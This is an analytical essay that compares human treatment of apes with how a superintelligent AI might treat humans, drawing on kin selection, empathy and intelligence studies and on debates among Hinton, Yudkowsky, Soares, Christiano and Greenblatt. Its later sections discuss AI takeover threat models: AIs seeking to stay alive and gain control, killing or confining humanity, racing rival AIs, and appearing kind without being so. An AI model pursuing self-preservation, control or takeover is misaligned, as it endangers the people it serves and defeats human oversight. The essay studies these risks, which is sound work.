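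Conservation can also be done with local people's consent. In August 2025, communities in the Usala corridor, also in eastern Congo, gained legal control of four connected forests where Grauer's gorillas live. Local leaders had asked for this, and organisers spent 18 months obtaining consent village by village. But Usala is extremely remote, and its people had their own reason to want control, since miners and migrants were threatening the forest.

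Humans had power over apes long before they protected them effectively. People had been able to kill gorillas for thousands of years, and modern guns made it easy. Belgium's colonial government created a national park in the Virungas in 1925, largely to protect gorillas, but the population was still falling half a century later. Guards and vets began to reverse the decline only in the 1980s, when about 250 gorillas remained there. Optimists can reasonably say that moral concern takes time to develop and that people did eventually protect the gorillas, but the gorillas survived that long partly by luck. A run of bad years or a single epidemic in the 1970s could have wiped them out.

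### On whose terms

In these cases, apes are protected more in some of the four senses set out earlier than in others. The mountain gorilla population is surviving well, and vets also save individual gorillas. But the gorillas' self-determination is limited, because people follow the habituated groups every day, bring tourists to see them and decide which injuries to treat. They still choose their own food, mates and companions, which gives them much more self-determination than zoo gorillas have.

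Sandra, the orangutan in the Buenos Aires case, had a son in 1999, and the zoo later sent him to an animal park in China. Nobody can ask an orangutan whether she accepts losing her child for the sake of a collection or a breeding plan.

The priorities behind the Spanish bill are the opposite of those behind a breeding programme. The bill would have banned breeding in every kind of centre, so Spain's captive population would eventually have died out. Its supporters think that an ape should not be born into captivity, even to insure its species against extinction. Someone who cares most about preserving species could see the ban as a serious mistake. Both sides are trying to protect apes, but the apes have no say in which view prevails.

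The court cases have a similar limitation. Lawyers chose which apes to represent, decided the apes would be better off elsewhere and asked for a sanctuary. They were probably right about Cecilia, who had been living alone. But people run sanctuaries too, and an ape that has spent its life in a zoo usually cannot survive in the wild.

Humans rarely give weight to what apes want, except in research centres that let them leave a test. People have to give up much more when apes want land. If the Virunga gorillas need more forest, governments will have to persuade or force farmers to leave their fields.

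## Whether kinship, similarity or intelligence produces care

Some humans care about apes, as the work of rangers, vets and lawyers on behalf of some of them shows. Whether other capable agents would care too depends on what produces that care. People who expect care to arise by itself usually attribute it to kinship, similarity or intelligence. "Care" here means roughly what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. A collector who wants the world to contain gorillas but gives no weight to what the gorillas want does not care about them in this sense.

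### Kinship

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. A tendency to help spreads if:

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. r is 1/2 for a child or full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

A woman who shares her food in a famine might have one child fewer as a result, while the person she feeds has three more. If that person is her sister, rB (relatedness times benefit) is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency to share spreads. If it is her cousin, rB is only 0.375 and the tendency dies out. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for it to spread.

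It is tempting to apply the rule to whole species. Humans share about 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees and even more with Neanderthals, so r might seem to be close to 1. But by that reasoning it would be close to 1 for every stranger in the street, and people would ruin themselves for anyone who asked. What matters is how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the helper's population to carry the gene for helping:

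r = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Here p is the chance that the recipient carries the gene, and q is how common it is in the population. If 10% of the population carry the gene, a carrier's sibling has a one-half chance of inheriting the same copy and otherwise the usual 10% chance of carrying it, so p is 0.55 and r is (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.5. For an unrelated neighbour, p is 0.10, so r is zero.

A gene that made modern humans help Neanderthals could spread among modern humans only if it led to more modern humans who carried it. Feeding a Neanderthal left the helper with less food and led to more Neanderthals, so it did not help the gene spread, however similar the two genomes were. If the extra Neanderthals then hunted the same game as the helper's family, the gene was even less likely to spread. The children of mixed couples were an exception, because a modern human parent was as closely related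 to them as to children they had with another modern human.

Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies spread, though, and the feelings behind those tendencies can extend beyond kin. Animals cannot read each other's DNA, so they rely on rough cues, such as who grew up in the same nest or what a baby looks like. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks, and people dote on puppies. Kin selection may therefore have given humans some tenderness towards apes as a side effect, but that depends on whether apes trigger these cues, not on how closely they are related to us.

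### A mother and her baby

Hinton's example of a mother and her baby is the best-known case of a capable party serving a much less capable one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his talk at an August 2025 conference in Las Vegas. He expected smart AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and thought that humans should not try to dominate them. He proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" instead, because a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. TechCentral.ie has since quoted him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

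Mothers do show that a great difference in ability need not prevent years of demanding care. But Hamilton's rule predicts care most strongly in this relationship, because the baby carries half its mother's genes and its survival often depends on her help. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton himself stresses how strongly evolution shaped the bond: a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it, and she genuinely cares. For as long as there have been mammals, females who responded less to their young have left fewer descendants, but humans have not been under comparable selection to look after gorillas.

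The baby's control over its mother also has limits. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Selection therefore favours mothers who stop nursing once more milk would harm their future children more than it helps this one, and babies who demand milk until the harm is twice the benefit. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy gathered evidence that human mothers have often abandoned newborns when they had too little food or help. Maternal love is powerful, but it varies with circumstances that a baby can do little to change.

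If family roles apply to AI at all, humans would be more like the parents than the baby. Natural selection favors caring for old parents less strongly than caring for babies, because old parents will have few or no further children.

Hinton wants developers to build maternal care into AI and does not claim that it will appear by itself. Entrepreneur reports that he did not know how they could do this technically. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, according to TechCentral.ie, that maternal instincts in humans are closely connected with chemistry and physiology. This is good reason to doubt that anyone could copy the human mechanism into a computer, but a different mechanism might do the same job, as a camera does some of the work of an eye.

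A harder problem is whether the instinct would last. In 2025 Hinton argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want humans to die. By October 2026 he was less sure, and questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to modify its own code, according to a news agency report cited in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. His earlier argument works for an AI that cares about humans above all else. An AI with many other goals might keep some concern for humans but weaken it whenever it interfered with those goals, even without deciding to abandon it.

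### Similarity

People feel more for species that are more like them. Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre tested this in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), an online survey of 3,509 people. They showed each person pairs of photographs of organisms ranging from close relatives of humans to plants. One question was which organism's feelings the person could understand better, and another was which one they would save first if both were in danger of death.

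Empathy fell steeply with the time since a species' ancestors separated from ours, then levelled off at a minimum for very distant species. Choices about whom to save followed a similar pattern. The team thinks this is because close relatives share more visible features with humans, and these features trigger responses people normally have to one another.

This is good evidence that resemblance attracts sympathy, but people who chose a photograph of an orangutan over one of a jellyfish did not have to give up anything, such as a field, to save the animal.

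Resemblance can also lead to competitive exclusion, in which one species drives out another, because close relatives tend to eat the same foods and live in the same places. Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the struggle for existence is generally harsher between species of the same genus than between distant ones. But shared ancestry is only a rough guide to whether two species need the same things, and experiments have given mixed results. Cyrille Violle and colleagues kept ten species of single-celled organisms in pairs, and reported in *Phylogenetic limiting similarity and competitive exclusion* (2011) that one species drove out the other more often and faster when the two were closely related. Anita Narwani and colleagues (2013) found no such effect among freshwater green algae.

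Similarity was probably a fairly good guide to how much humans and other hominins competed for resources. Humans may have felt a great deal of sympathy for Neanderthals and feel little for jellyfish, but only Neanderthals needed the same land as humans to survive. Similarity can therefore make the stronger party more willing to help, but also mean that it has to give up more to do so. Which effect wins depends on how scarce the shared resource is.

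### How apes treat their relatives

Chimpanzees and gorillas are equally closely related wherever they meet, but they don't always behave the same way toward each other. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees on gorillas in the wild* (2021) describes two attacks that Lara Southern, Tobias Deschner and Simone Pika saw in 2019 at Loango National Park in Gabon. The encounters lasted 52 and 79 minutes, and the chimpanzees greatly outnumbered the gorillas both times. The adult gorillas defended their young and escaped, but the chimpanzees killed two infants separated from their mothers.

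Chimpanzees and gorillas at Loango had met peacefully before the chimpanzees attacked. The researchers suggest that competition for food may have caused the attacks, perhaps because fruit had become scarcer. The chimpanzees may also have been hunting.

*Interspecific interactions between sympatric apes* (2022), by Crickette Sanz and colleagues, reports much friendlier relations in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo, based on about two decades of observations. Chimpanzees and gorillas fed in the same trees, their young played together, and some individuals associated with particular members of the other species for years. The two species liked many of the same fruits, so a shared diet does not have to lead to killing. It may do so only when food is scarce or when one side can attack at little risk.

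Chimpanzees and bonobos differ even in how they treat their own species. For *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees, mostly of members of other communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers had watched bonobos for less time, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in killings.

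Bonobos can also be generous to outsiders. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed 31 adults from two neighbouring groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo for two years (*Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, 2023). Members of the two groups groomed each other, shared food and formed alliances, even when they were unrelated. The bonobos who helped most within their own group were also the most likely to form ties with the other group, and they tended to choose cooperative partners.

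Chimpanzees and bonobos do not differ greatly in intelligence, and they are equally closely related to humans. One popular explanation for why bonobos are less violent is that they live south of the Congo River, where there are no gorillas to eat the plants on the forest floor. With more food close at hand, bonobos can travel in larger parties, so a group of males rarely finds a member of a neighbouring community alone. Nobody has shown that this is the main reason, but if it is even partly right, the presence or absence of gorillas helped determine how violent our two closest living relatives became.

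### Intelligence

People who claim that intelligence leads to kindness usually argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would understand what it is like for others to suffer, see that nothing makes its own suffering matter more than theirs, and so start to take theirs into account. "Are We Their Chimps?" expresses a similar hope for when a capable system comes to know its human precursors.

Understanding what people want does not by itself make an AI care about them, and this is the weak point in the argument that intelligence produces care. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of people asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In his example, a moderately intelligent AI would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for a better world to live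 in. More intelligence removes the misunderstanding here, but the AI will act on what people meant only if that is its goal. Among humans, a fraudster who understands lonely people very well takes more of their money. Hinton added that more intelligence might make us safer if our well-being were the AI's main concern, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

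Some psychological studies of intelligence and moral attitudes support the hopeful view that intelligence produces care. Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970 and reported in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008) that those who did better on intelligence tests at ten were less racist and more supportive of working women at 30. Education accounted for part of the link.

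The same group of people provides a better test of concern for other species, because giving up meat is a sacrifice that animals cannot demand. Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007), in *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, found that 4.5% of 8,170 people were vegetarian at 30. Each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ, about 15 points, was associated with 1.38 times the odds of being vegetarian, or 1.20 times after adjusting for sex, social class and education.

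Even on the larger estimate, about 94 in 100 people whose intelligence was a standard deviation above average would not be vegetarian, since odds of 4.5 to 95.5 multiplied by 1.38 give a probability of about 6%. Some vegetarians also choose their diet for their health, and a third of those in the study said they ate fish or chicken. Intelligence does seem to be connected with concern for animals, but much too weakly to support a claim about what capable agents usually do.

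Other studies suggest that intelligence affects whom people dislike more than whether they dislike anyone. In *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (2016), Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford studied a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People who scored lower on cognitive ability were more hostile to groups seen as liberal or unconventional, while those who scored higher were more hostile to groups seen as conservative and conventional. Both showed about the same amount of bias overall. A 2013 review of 48 samples by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found little or no relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or willingness to manipulate people.

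Intelligence seems to help people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people play repeated games in which cheating pays once but makes later rounds worse. They report that groups with higher test scores learned to cooperate more and earned more, mainly because they were better at considering later consequences. But each player in these games could punish the other. A gorilla cannot punish a mining company, so the same foresight gives the company much less reason to spare it.

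All these studies also compare people with broadly similar emotions. They can show whether more intelligence leads people who already have some sympathy to extend it, but not whether intelligence would create sympathy in a mind that had none.

### Why moral concern widened

Over the past few centuries many people have come to care about those their ancestors enslaved, conquered or ignored, and some now care about animals. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer credits much of this to reason. Helping kin and trading favours evolved first. Once people in groups had to justify themselves to one another, they needed reasons that a neutral person could accept, since "because it benefits me" persuaded nobody. An honest reasoner then notices that such reasons apply equally to the next tribe, and eventually to any animal that can suffer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because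 it may take people much further than they intended to go.

If Singer is right, a superintelligence might extend its moral concern further than any human has. But his argument is strongest for a mind that already wants to justify itself to others. People in a group need to justify themselves because they depend on each other's goodwill, and an AI powerful enough to ignore everyone might not need to.

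The timing also suggests that intelligence was not enough. Aristotle was an exceptionally able reasoner, yet he defended slavery. The Britons who abolished it in most of their empire in 1833 were hardly more intelligent than he was, but they had different institutions, beliefs and sources of income. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that humans extend concern to outsiders mainly when life is secure, and become more exclusive when outsiders seem to threaten them with violence, disease or competition. On their account, good institutions matter because they create that security. The economist Benjamin Friedman similarly argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people whose living standards are rising are more tolerant and generous than people whose incomes have stalled.

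These accounts could be good news about AI, since a superintelligence might be very rich and very secure. But wealth has not made people uniformly kinder to animals. Rising incomes have paid for veterinary care for gorillas, but also for factory farms. The world now produces roughly twice as much meat per person as it did in 1961, because people who escape poverty can afford to eat more of it.

Oppressed people also did much to end their own oppression. Enslaved people in Jamaica rose up in 1831, which helped to persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. Women and colonised peoples organised, went on strike and sometimes fought. The default-care claim is about what the stronger party does without such pressure, so much of this history is not evidence for it. Concern for animals is a fairer test because animals can't campaign for themselves. That concern has grown, but it came late and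 has had much less effect.

### Was human kindness an accident?

Even if capability doesn't produce care by itself, the only species known to have built an advanced civilisation does care somewhat about the weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, argue that this came from a series of accidents. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, describes several:

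- Our ancestors needed to predict each other, and it was easiest to use their own brains as a model. Imagining someone else's pain therefore hurts a little, which is why people wince when a stranger drops a rock on their toe.
- They lived in tribes and needed allies, so they evolved a capacity for friendship.
- They were not clever enough to track kinship and favours exactly. Feelings about family, lovers and friends blurred into a general goodwill that could apply to anyone.
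- Much later, Christians came to believe that God had made all people equal in the eyes of Heaven, which helped to end slavery.

Yudkowsky and Soares think aliens with a different history might lack this goodwill. A species that was good at arithmetic before it became social could have evolved to help each relative in exact proportion to the genes they shared. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think AI is much less likely to care. An AI doesn't have a human body or start out with a humanlike brain, so it can't learn to predict human pain from its own.

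Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this argument in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He agreed that human kindness has many particular causes, but denied that they show that kindness is rare. He argued that nobody had explained why the human version of each feature should be unusually good at producing kindness, and that other species would have their own peculiarities, some of which would produce kindness too. If anything, he thought, a long list of causes is evidence against humans being exceptional, because the effects of many separate causes tend to average out.

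The disagreement depends partly on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose ten features each have an even chance of arising in some new kind of mind. If kindness needs all ten, about one mind in a thousand will have it. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, all but about one in a thousand will have some. The items on Yudkowsky and Soares's list don't fit either extreme neatly. The tendency to wince and the need for allies look like separate sources of goodwill, but religious universalism probably built on existing feelings and would have had little effect on a species without them.

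The religious example also has parallels in other traditions. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka, a Buddhist, issued edicts that forbade the killing of many kinds of animal, and Jains had already taught non-violence towards all living things. Christians lived with slavery for most of their history, and many defended it from the Bible. So human cultures have reached a universal concern by more than one route, which supports Christiano's view. But they all started with human brains, so we cannot tell from them how often other kinds of mind would do the same.

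Christiano also argued that AI systems have sources of kindness that evolution never provided. They learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for behaving well. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who puts the chance of a kind AI near zero. But the argument depends on the effects of training, so it supports alignment by default rather than the default-care claim. Rewarding kind behavior can also produce a system that has only learned when to appear kind.

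Christiano found one part of the case against him more convincing. Evolution shaped human feelings before our ancestors were intelligent enough to work out when kindness benefited them, and it has had little time to remove those feelings since, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. Christiano doubted that this would matter unless kindness put a system at a disadvantage during training, but he accepted that a system trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

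## Whether a small amount of care is enough

Christiano's hope requires only a tiny amount of kindness. By "kindness" he means caring about what existing weak agents want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He argued, for example, that people care a little about whether existing cows get what they want, and kill them only because doing so serves some other goal. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents existed. An AI could be far less kind than that and still keep humans alive, if it controlled enough resources.

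He still thought an AI takeover had about even odds of killing billions of people, and said people should try hard to avoid one. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. He disputed the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone because the AI would not care at all.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a completely indifferent AI would use the energy in sunlight and living things, and would have a reason to get rid of humans before they built a rival AI. He accepts that people have not wiped out cows, but thinks this is partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them.

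Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing humans. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference about humans would decide what happened to them.

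### Sunlight for Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, the AI would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he is rich.

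Yudkowsky does not think trade would save humans either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the stronger country may still gain more by taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was sometimes worth less than the hay they ate.

Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. One also argued that humans would be asking only to keep something they already had, not for a gift. These are fair objections to the example, but Yudkowsky was only answering people who thought an AI would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is large. He replied that Arnault could easily spend $77 on anything he wanted, and that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano could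 agree, because his argument starts from an AI that cares at least a little about humans surviving.

### Weight and cost

A simple rule combines the two arguments. The stronger party spares the weaker one if:

wG > C

The stronger party spares the weaker one if wG > C, where G is what the weaker party gains by being spared, C is what the stronger party loses by sparing it, and w is the weight the stronger party gives to the weaker one's gains. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with weight in place of relatedness. Yudkowsky's point is that if w is zero, the stronger party will not accept even the smallest loss. Christiano points out that a tiny w is enough when C is also tiny.

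If a population's survival counts as a gain of 1, and the resources needed to save it are measured as a share of everything the stronger party has, then the weight is the largest share that party would give up to save the population. For apes, a rough value is the share of world income spent on orangutan conservation, about 70 cents per million dollars. This could be too low, because people may have been willing to pay more than they did.

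The table keeps that weight fixed and varies the cost. It assumes each of the roughly 225 field staff in the Virungas costs $20,000 a year, including equipment and vets. For Borneo, it uses the 98,730 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat lost between 1973 and 2010 and assumes oil palms would earn $500 per hectare a year there. World output is the 2019 figure of $88 trillion.

| What people would be saving | Annual cost | Cost per million dollars of world output | Worth it at a weight of 70 cents per million? |
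|---|---|---|---|
| The Virunga mountain gorillas | $4.5 million | 5 cents | Yes |
| The lost orangutan forest | $4.9 billion | $56 | No |

The same small amount of care that is enough to save a few hundred gorillas is not enough to save an orangutan forest the size of Iceland. The forest could be lost without people caring any less about orangutans, because it was worth much more to them for other uses. Even if oil palms could have grown on only a tenth of it, saving it would have cost eight times what people were willing to pay.

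This calculation treats the populations as equally valuable. If people valued each ape equally instead, the forest would look much more worth saving because it held many more apes, but people do not seem to spend money that way. On these assumptions, the Virunga staff cost about $11,000 a year per gorilla, while conservationists spent a few hundred dollars a year per orangutan.

If an AI gave humans the same weight, and sparing them took a billionth of its resources, it would spare them. A billionth is a tenth of a cent per million dollars, about 700 times less than the AI would be willing to give up.

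### Would sparing humans be cheap?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also thinks that keeping humans alive would take very little from an AI. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that it would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

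A delay matters so little because he imagines a patient AI that plans to settle other galaxies. The expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later can settle fewer of them. If the reachable galaxies disappeared at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose one in 120 billion of them.

Delay would matter more to an impatient AI. Suppose it values anything it gets a year from now 10% less than the same thing today. By waiting a month, it would lose about 0.9% of the value of everything it could get, which is 12,000 times more than it would give up if it gave humans the weight people give to orangutans. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons slight care might fail, but adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

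Competition could also make it harder for an AI to spare humans. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster hardly increases what AIs get in total, but it could win one of them a much larger share, so an AI that stopped to protect humans might lose to one that did not.

The case of the apes suggests that this problem is serious. Saving the lost forest would have cost humanity as a whole about $56 per million dollars, which most people would hardly notice. But humanity as a whole did not make the decision. A company licensed to plant oil palms would have given up all its expected profit from that land by sparing the forest, while a rival planted somewhere else. Even if sparing the weaker party is cheap for everyone together, it also has to be cheap for whoever is about to clear the land, or the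 others have to share the cost.

The comparison with orangutans is too pessimistic if one AI has secure control and can wait, because sparing humans would then set it back only once, and by almost nothing. Christiano's premise is therefore plausible for such an AI, but much less so for several AIs racing to expand on Earth, where farms and pasture cover more than a third of the land.

Even a patient AI might keep humans alive in whatever way hinders it least. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for humans could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that moving everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month, while leaving Earth intact would delay the AI by up to three years. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000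 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about human survival and nothing else on Earth could use almost all the remaining sunlight for itself.

Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers would use even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total, but many people would regard that as death. One commenter pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans would need far more resources, because it would have to preserve their ecosystems.

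### Does slight care mean a share of the budget?

Another commenter questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them even a small share of its resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and they cost the same, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your money on apples. Preserving Earth might mean giving up only one galaxy out of a billion, but that galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and the AI might always have something it would rather do with them. Owning more galaxies does not make giving one up a smaller loss unless each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the last.

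Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, where someone gives up a small share of their resources even when they could do a lot with that share. He pointed out that people often care this way. For example, most would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

Spending on orangutans gives his view some support. It rose about 2.6-fold between 2000–2005 and 2015–2019, while world output roughly doubled, so people did not lose interest in orangutans as they found more things to buy. But this is one conservation cause over two decades, and the critic could accept this evidence. He thought human minds might work this way but a superintelligence probably would not, because insensitivity to the stakes would make it worse at many other tasks.

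A small budget for helping someone also does little good if there is a larger budget for harming them. Christiano is almost certainly right that people spend over a millionth of their resources on the welfare of weaker creatures. But as one reader of the exchange replied, they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs, and a chicken's prospects depend on both kinds of spending.

### Care for something slightly different

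Soares and Yudkowsky's main objection is that an AI might care about something close to human welfare but different enough to be disastrous. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that an AI acquires a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to satisfying it. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

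The AI's other preferences could also distort its care. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that parasites are eating alive. They would preserve an edited version of nature, and an AI might likewise preserve an edited version of humanity.

Soares made the same point about himself in his exchange with Christiano, saying he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected the idea of kindness to break down as a mind thought harder about it, so that an AI might end up being kind to some idealised human instead of to actual people.

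Christiano answered that ordinary people do not behave like this. He said that they try something else if a creature clearly hates their help, and that respecting what someone wants usually includes leaving them some autonomy. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to each step and still end up in a state they would never have chosen. But he moved slightly towards Christiano's view, giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive but warp them.

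One commenter on that exchange loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their own resources to end it. They liked chickens and wished them well, but would not "bat an eyelid" at a future without them. This concern is real and would make a big difference to the chickens alive today. But someone who mainly wants chickens not to suffer can get what they want if there are no chickens. An AI with that attitude to humans might treat everyone alive today very well and let humanity die out after them.

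Another commenter said in a single sentence that they felt obliged to respect what bacteria are trying to do and that all bacteria should go vegan.

### Does conservation give apes what they want?

Conservation mostly does not distort wild mountain gorillas, which counts against the view that care usually distorts what it protects. As far as anyone can tell, gorillas want food, the company of their group and safety from attack, and rangers help them keep all three. Nobody in the Virungas has tried to breed gentler males, although males there kill infants.

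This evidence is weaker than it looks, because conservationists could not redesign gorillas even if they wanted to. Soares and Yudkowsky's claim is about agents powerful enough to get exactly what they want. Animals that people control more closely are a better test. Zoos decide which gorillas may breed and where they live. Dog breeders have had even more control, and although pug breeders generally love pugs, they have given them such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Across wild gorillas, zoo gorillas and dogs, people have changed the animals more where they had more power to do so, as Soares and Yudkowsky would predict.

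Christiano can reply that his argument concerned a weaker species that can say clearly what it wants. A pug cannot object to the nose it was bred to have. When researchers found an easy way for chimpanzees to refuse a test, by walking out, some of the researchers accepted the refusal. Humans could tell an AI far more than a chimpanzee can tell a researcher.

Being able to object has not always been enough, however. From the 1880s, the Canadian government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools. Officials said the schools were for the children's own good. Many parents objected, but the schools continued for generations. People who are sure they know what is good for others can treat an objection as more evidence that the others need help.

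So distortion is a danger even when the care is sincere. But the animal cases do not support Soares and Yudkowsky's stronger view that nearly all forms of slight care would turn out about as badly for humans as indifference. Most pet dogs are fed, sheltered and fond of their owners, and a pug's life, though worse than it should be, is not as bad as death. On this evidence, an AI that cared slightly about humans could plausibly leave them alive but altered, or in conditions they had not chosen.

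### Estimates of deaths in an AI takeover

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts altering someone's mind without their consent as death if it makes them a very different person.

He starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small reason is not enough:

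0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

That leaves about 30% of cases in which slight motivation is missing or fails. He lowers this to 25%, mainly because the AI might care a lot. He thinks humanity would go extinct from this in 15% of cases. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI wants to kill or alter people, and about 5% because killing everyone helps it take over. In the remaining 75% of cases, humanity survives but he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about another 25% of humanity to the expected deaths.

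Much of his optimism depends on trade rather than on the AI caring about humans. He thinks others, such as alien civilisations that care about species like ours, might reward the AI for sparing us. Some of this trade would be "acausal", meaning that two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. When a commenter asked how much of his hope came from trade, he guessed 60%. He later put the chance that the AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive at about 35%. So although he is one of the more hopeful people in this dispute, he thinks an AI that had taken over would probably not care even that much. However, he was considering only AIs that had already gone badly against their developers' intentions, so his figure for AI systems in general could be much higher.

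Others are more pessimistic. One reader of his essay gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any reason, including trade, to care even a little. In 2026 John Clark Levin estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, though he expected either very few deaths or near-total extinction. He saw few ways for an AI to kill billions and then leave the rest alone. If its factories began to boil the oceans, he argued, people would fight back desperately and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them.

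Levin's argument is strongest if the AI starts doing visible damage while people can still resist. Greenblatt's calculation about industrial expansion concerns an AI that already has effectively all the power and would have little to fear from the survivors. How humans treat apes is no guide to the more dangerous period before that. Sparing gorillas has never put humanity at risk, because they cannot build a weapon that threatens people. Humans might be able to build a second superintelligence, so sparing them would be riskier for the first one until it was secure.

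*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that, once secure, a superintelligence could protect humanity using only a fraction of whatever resources it had set aside for humans, provided it was aligned enough not to let them die out when saving them took almost no resources. But humans would have no say in the size of their share. Replying to Greenblatt, Soares said they agreed that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people as something like zoo animals.

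## How much these cases can show about AI

*Homo sapiens* is the stronger party in almost every case that either side of this debate relies on. Neanderthals, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all faced the same species, with its particular instincts, so their fates are good evidence about humans but much weaker evidence about capable agents in general.

### One species observed five times

Suppose the default-care claim implies an 80% chance that a stronger party will protect any given relative, while a rival theory puts the chance at 20%. If the stronger party fails to protect one, the rival theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and the default-care claim gave it 0.2, so the case counts 4 to 1 against default care. If five such cases are independent, the ratios multiply:

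(0.8/0.2)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024

Suppose each intelligent species has a fixed character and treats all its relatives the same way. After we see how it treats one of them, the other four cases add nothing, and the evidence stays at 4 to 1.

What someone should believe depends heavily on whether the five cases are independent. A person who starts out 10 to 1 in favour of default care should end up about 100 to 1 against it if they are, but still 2.5 to 1 in favour if they are really one case observed five times.

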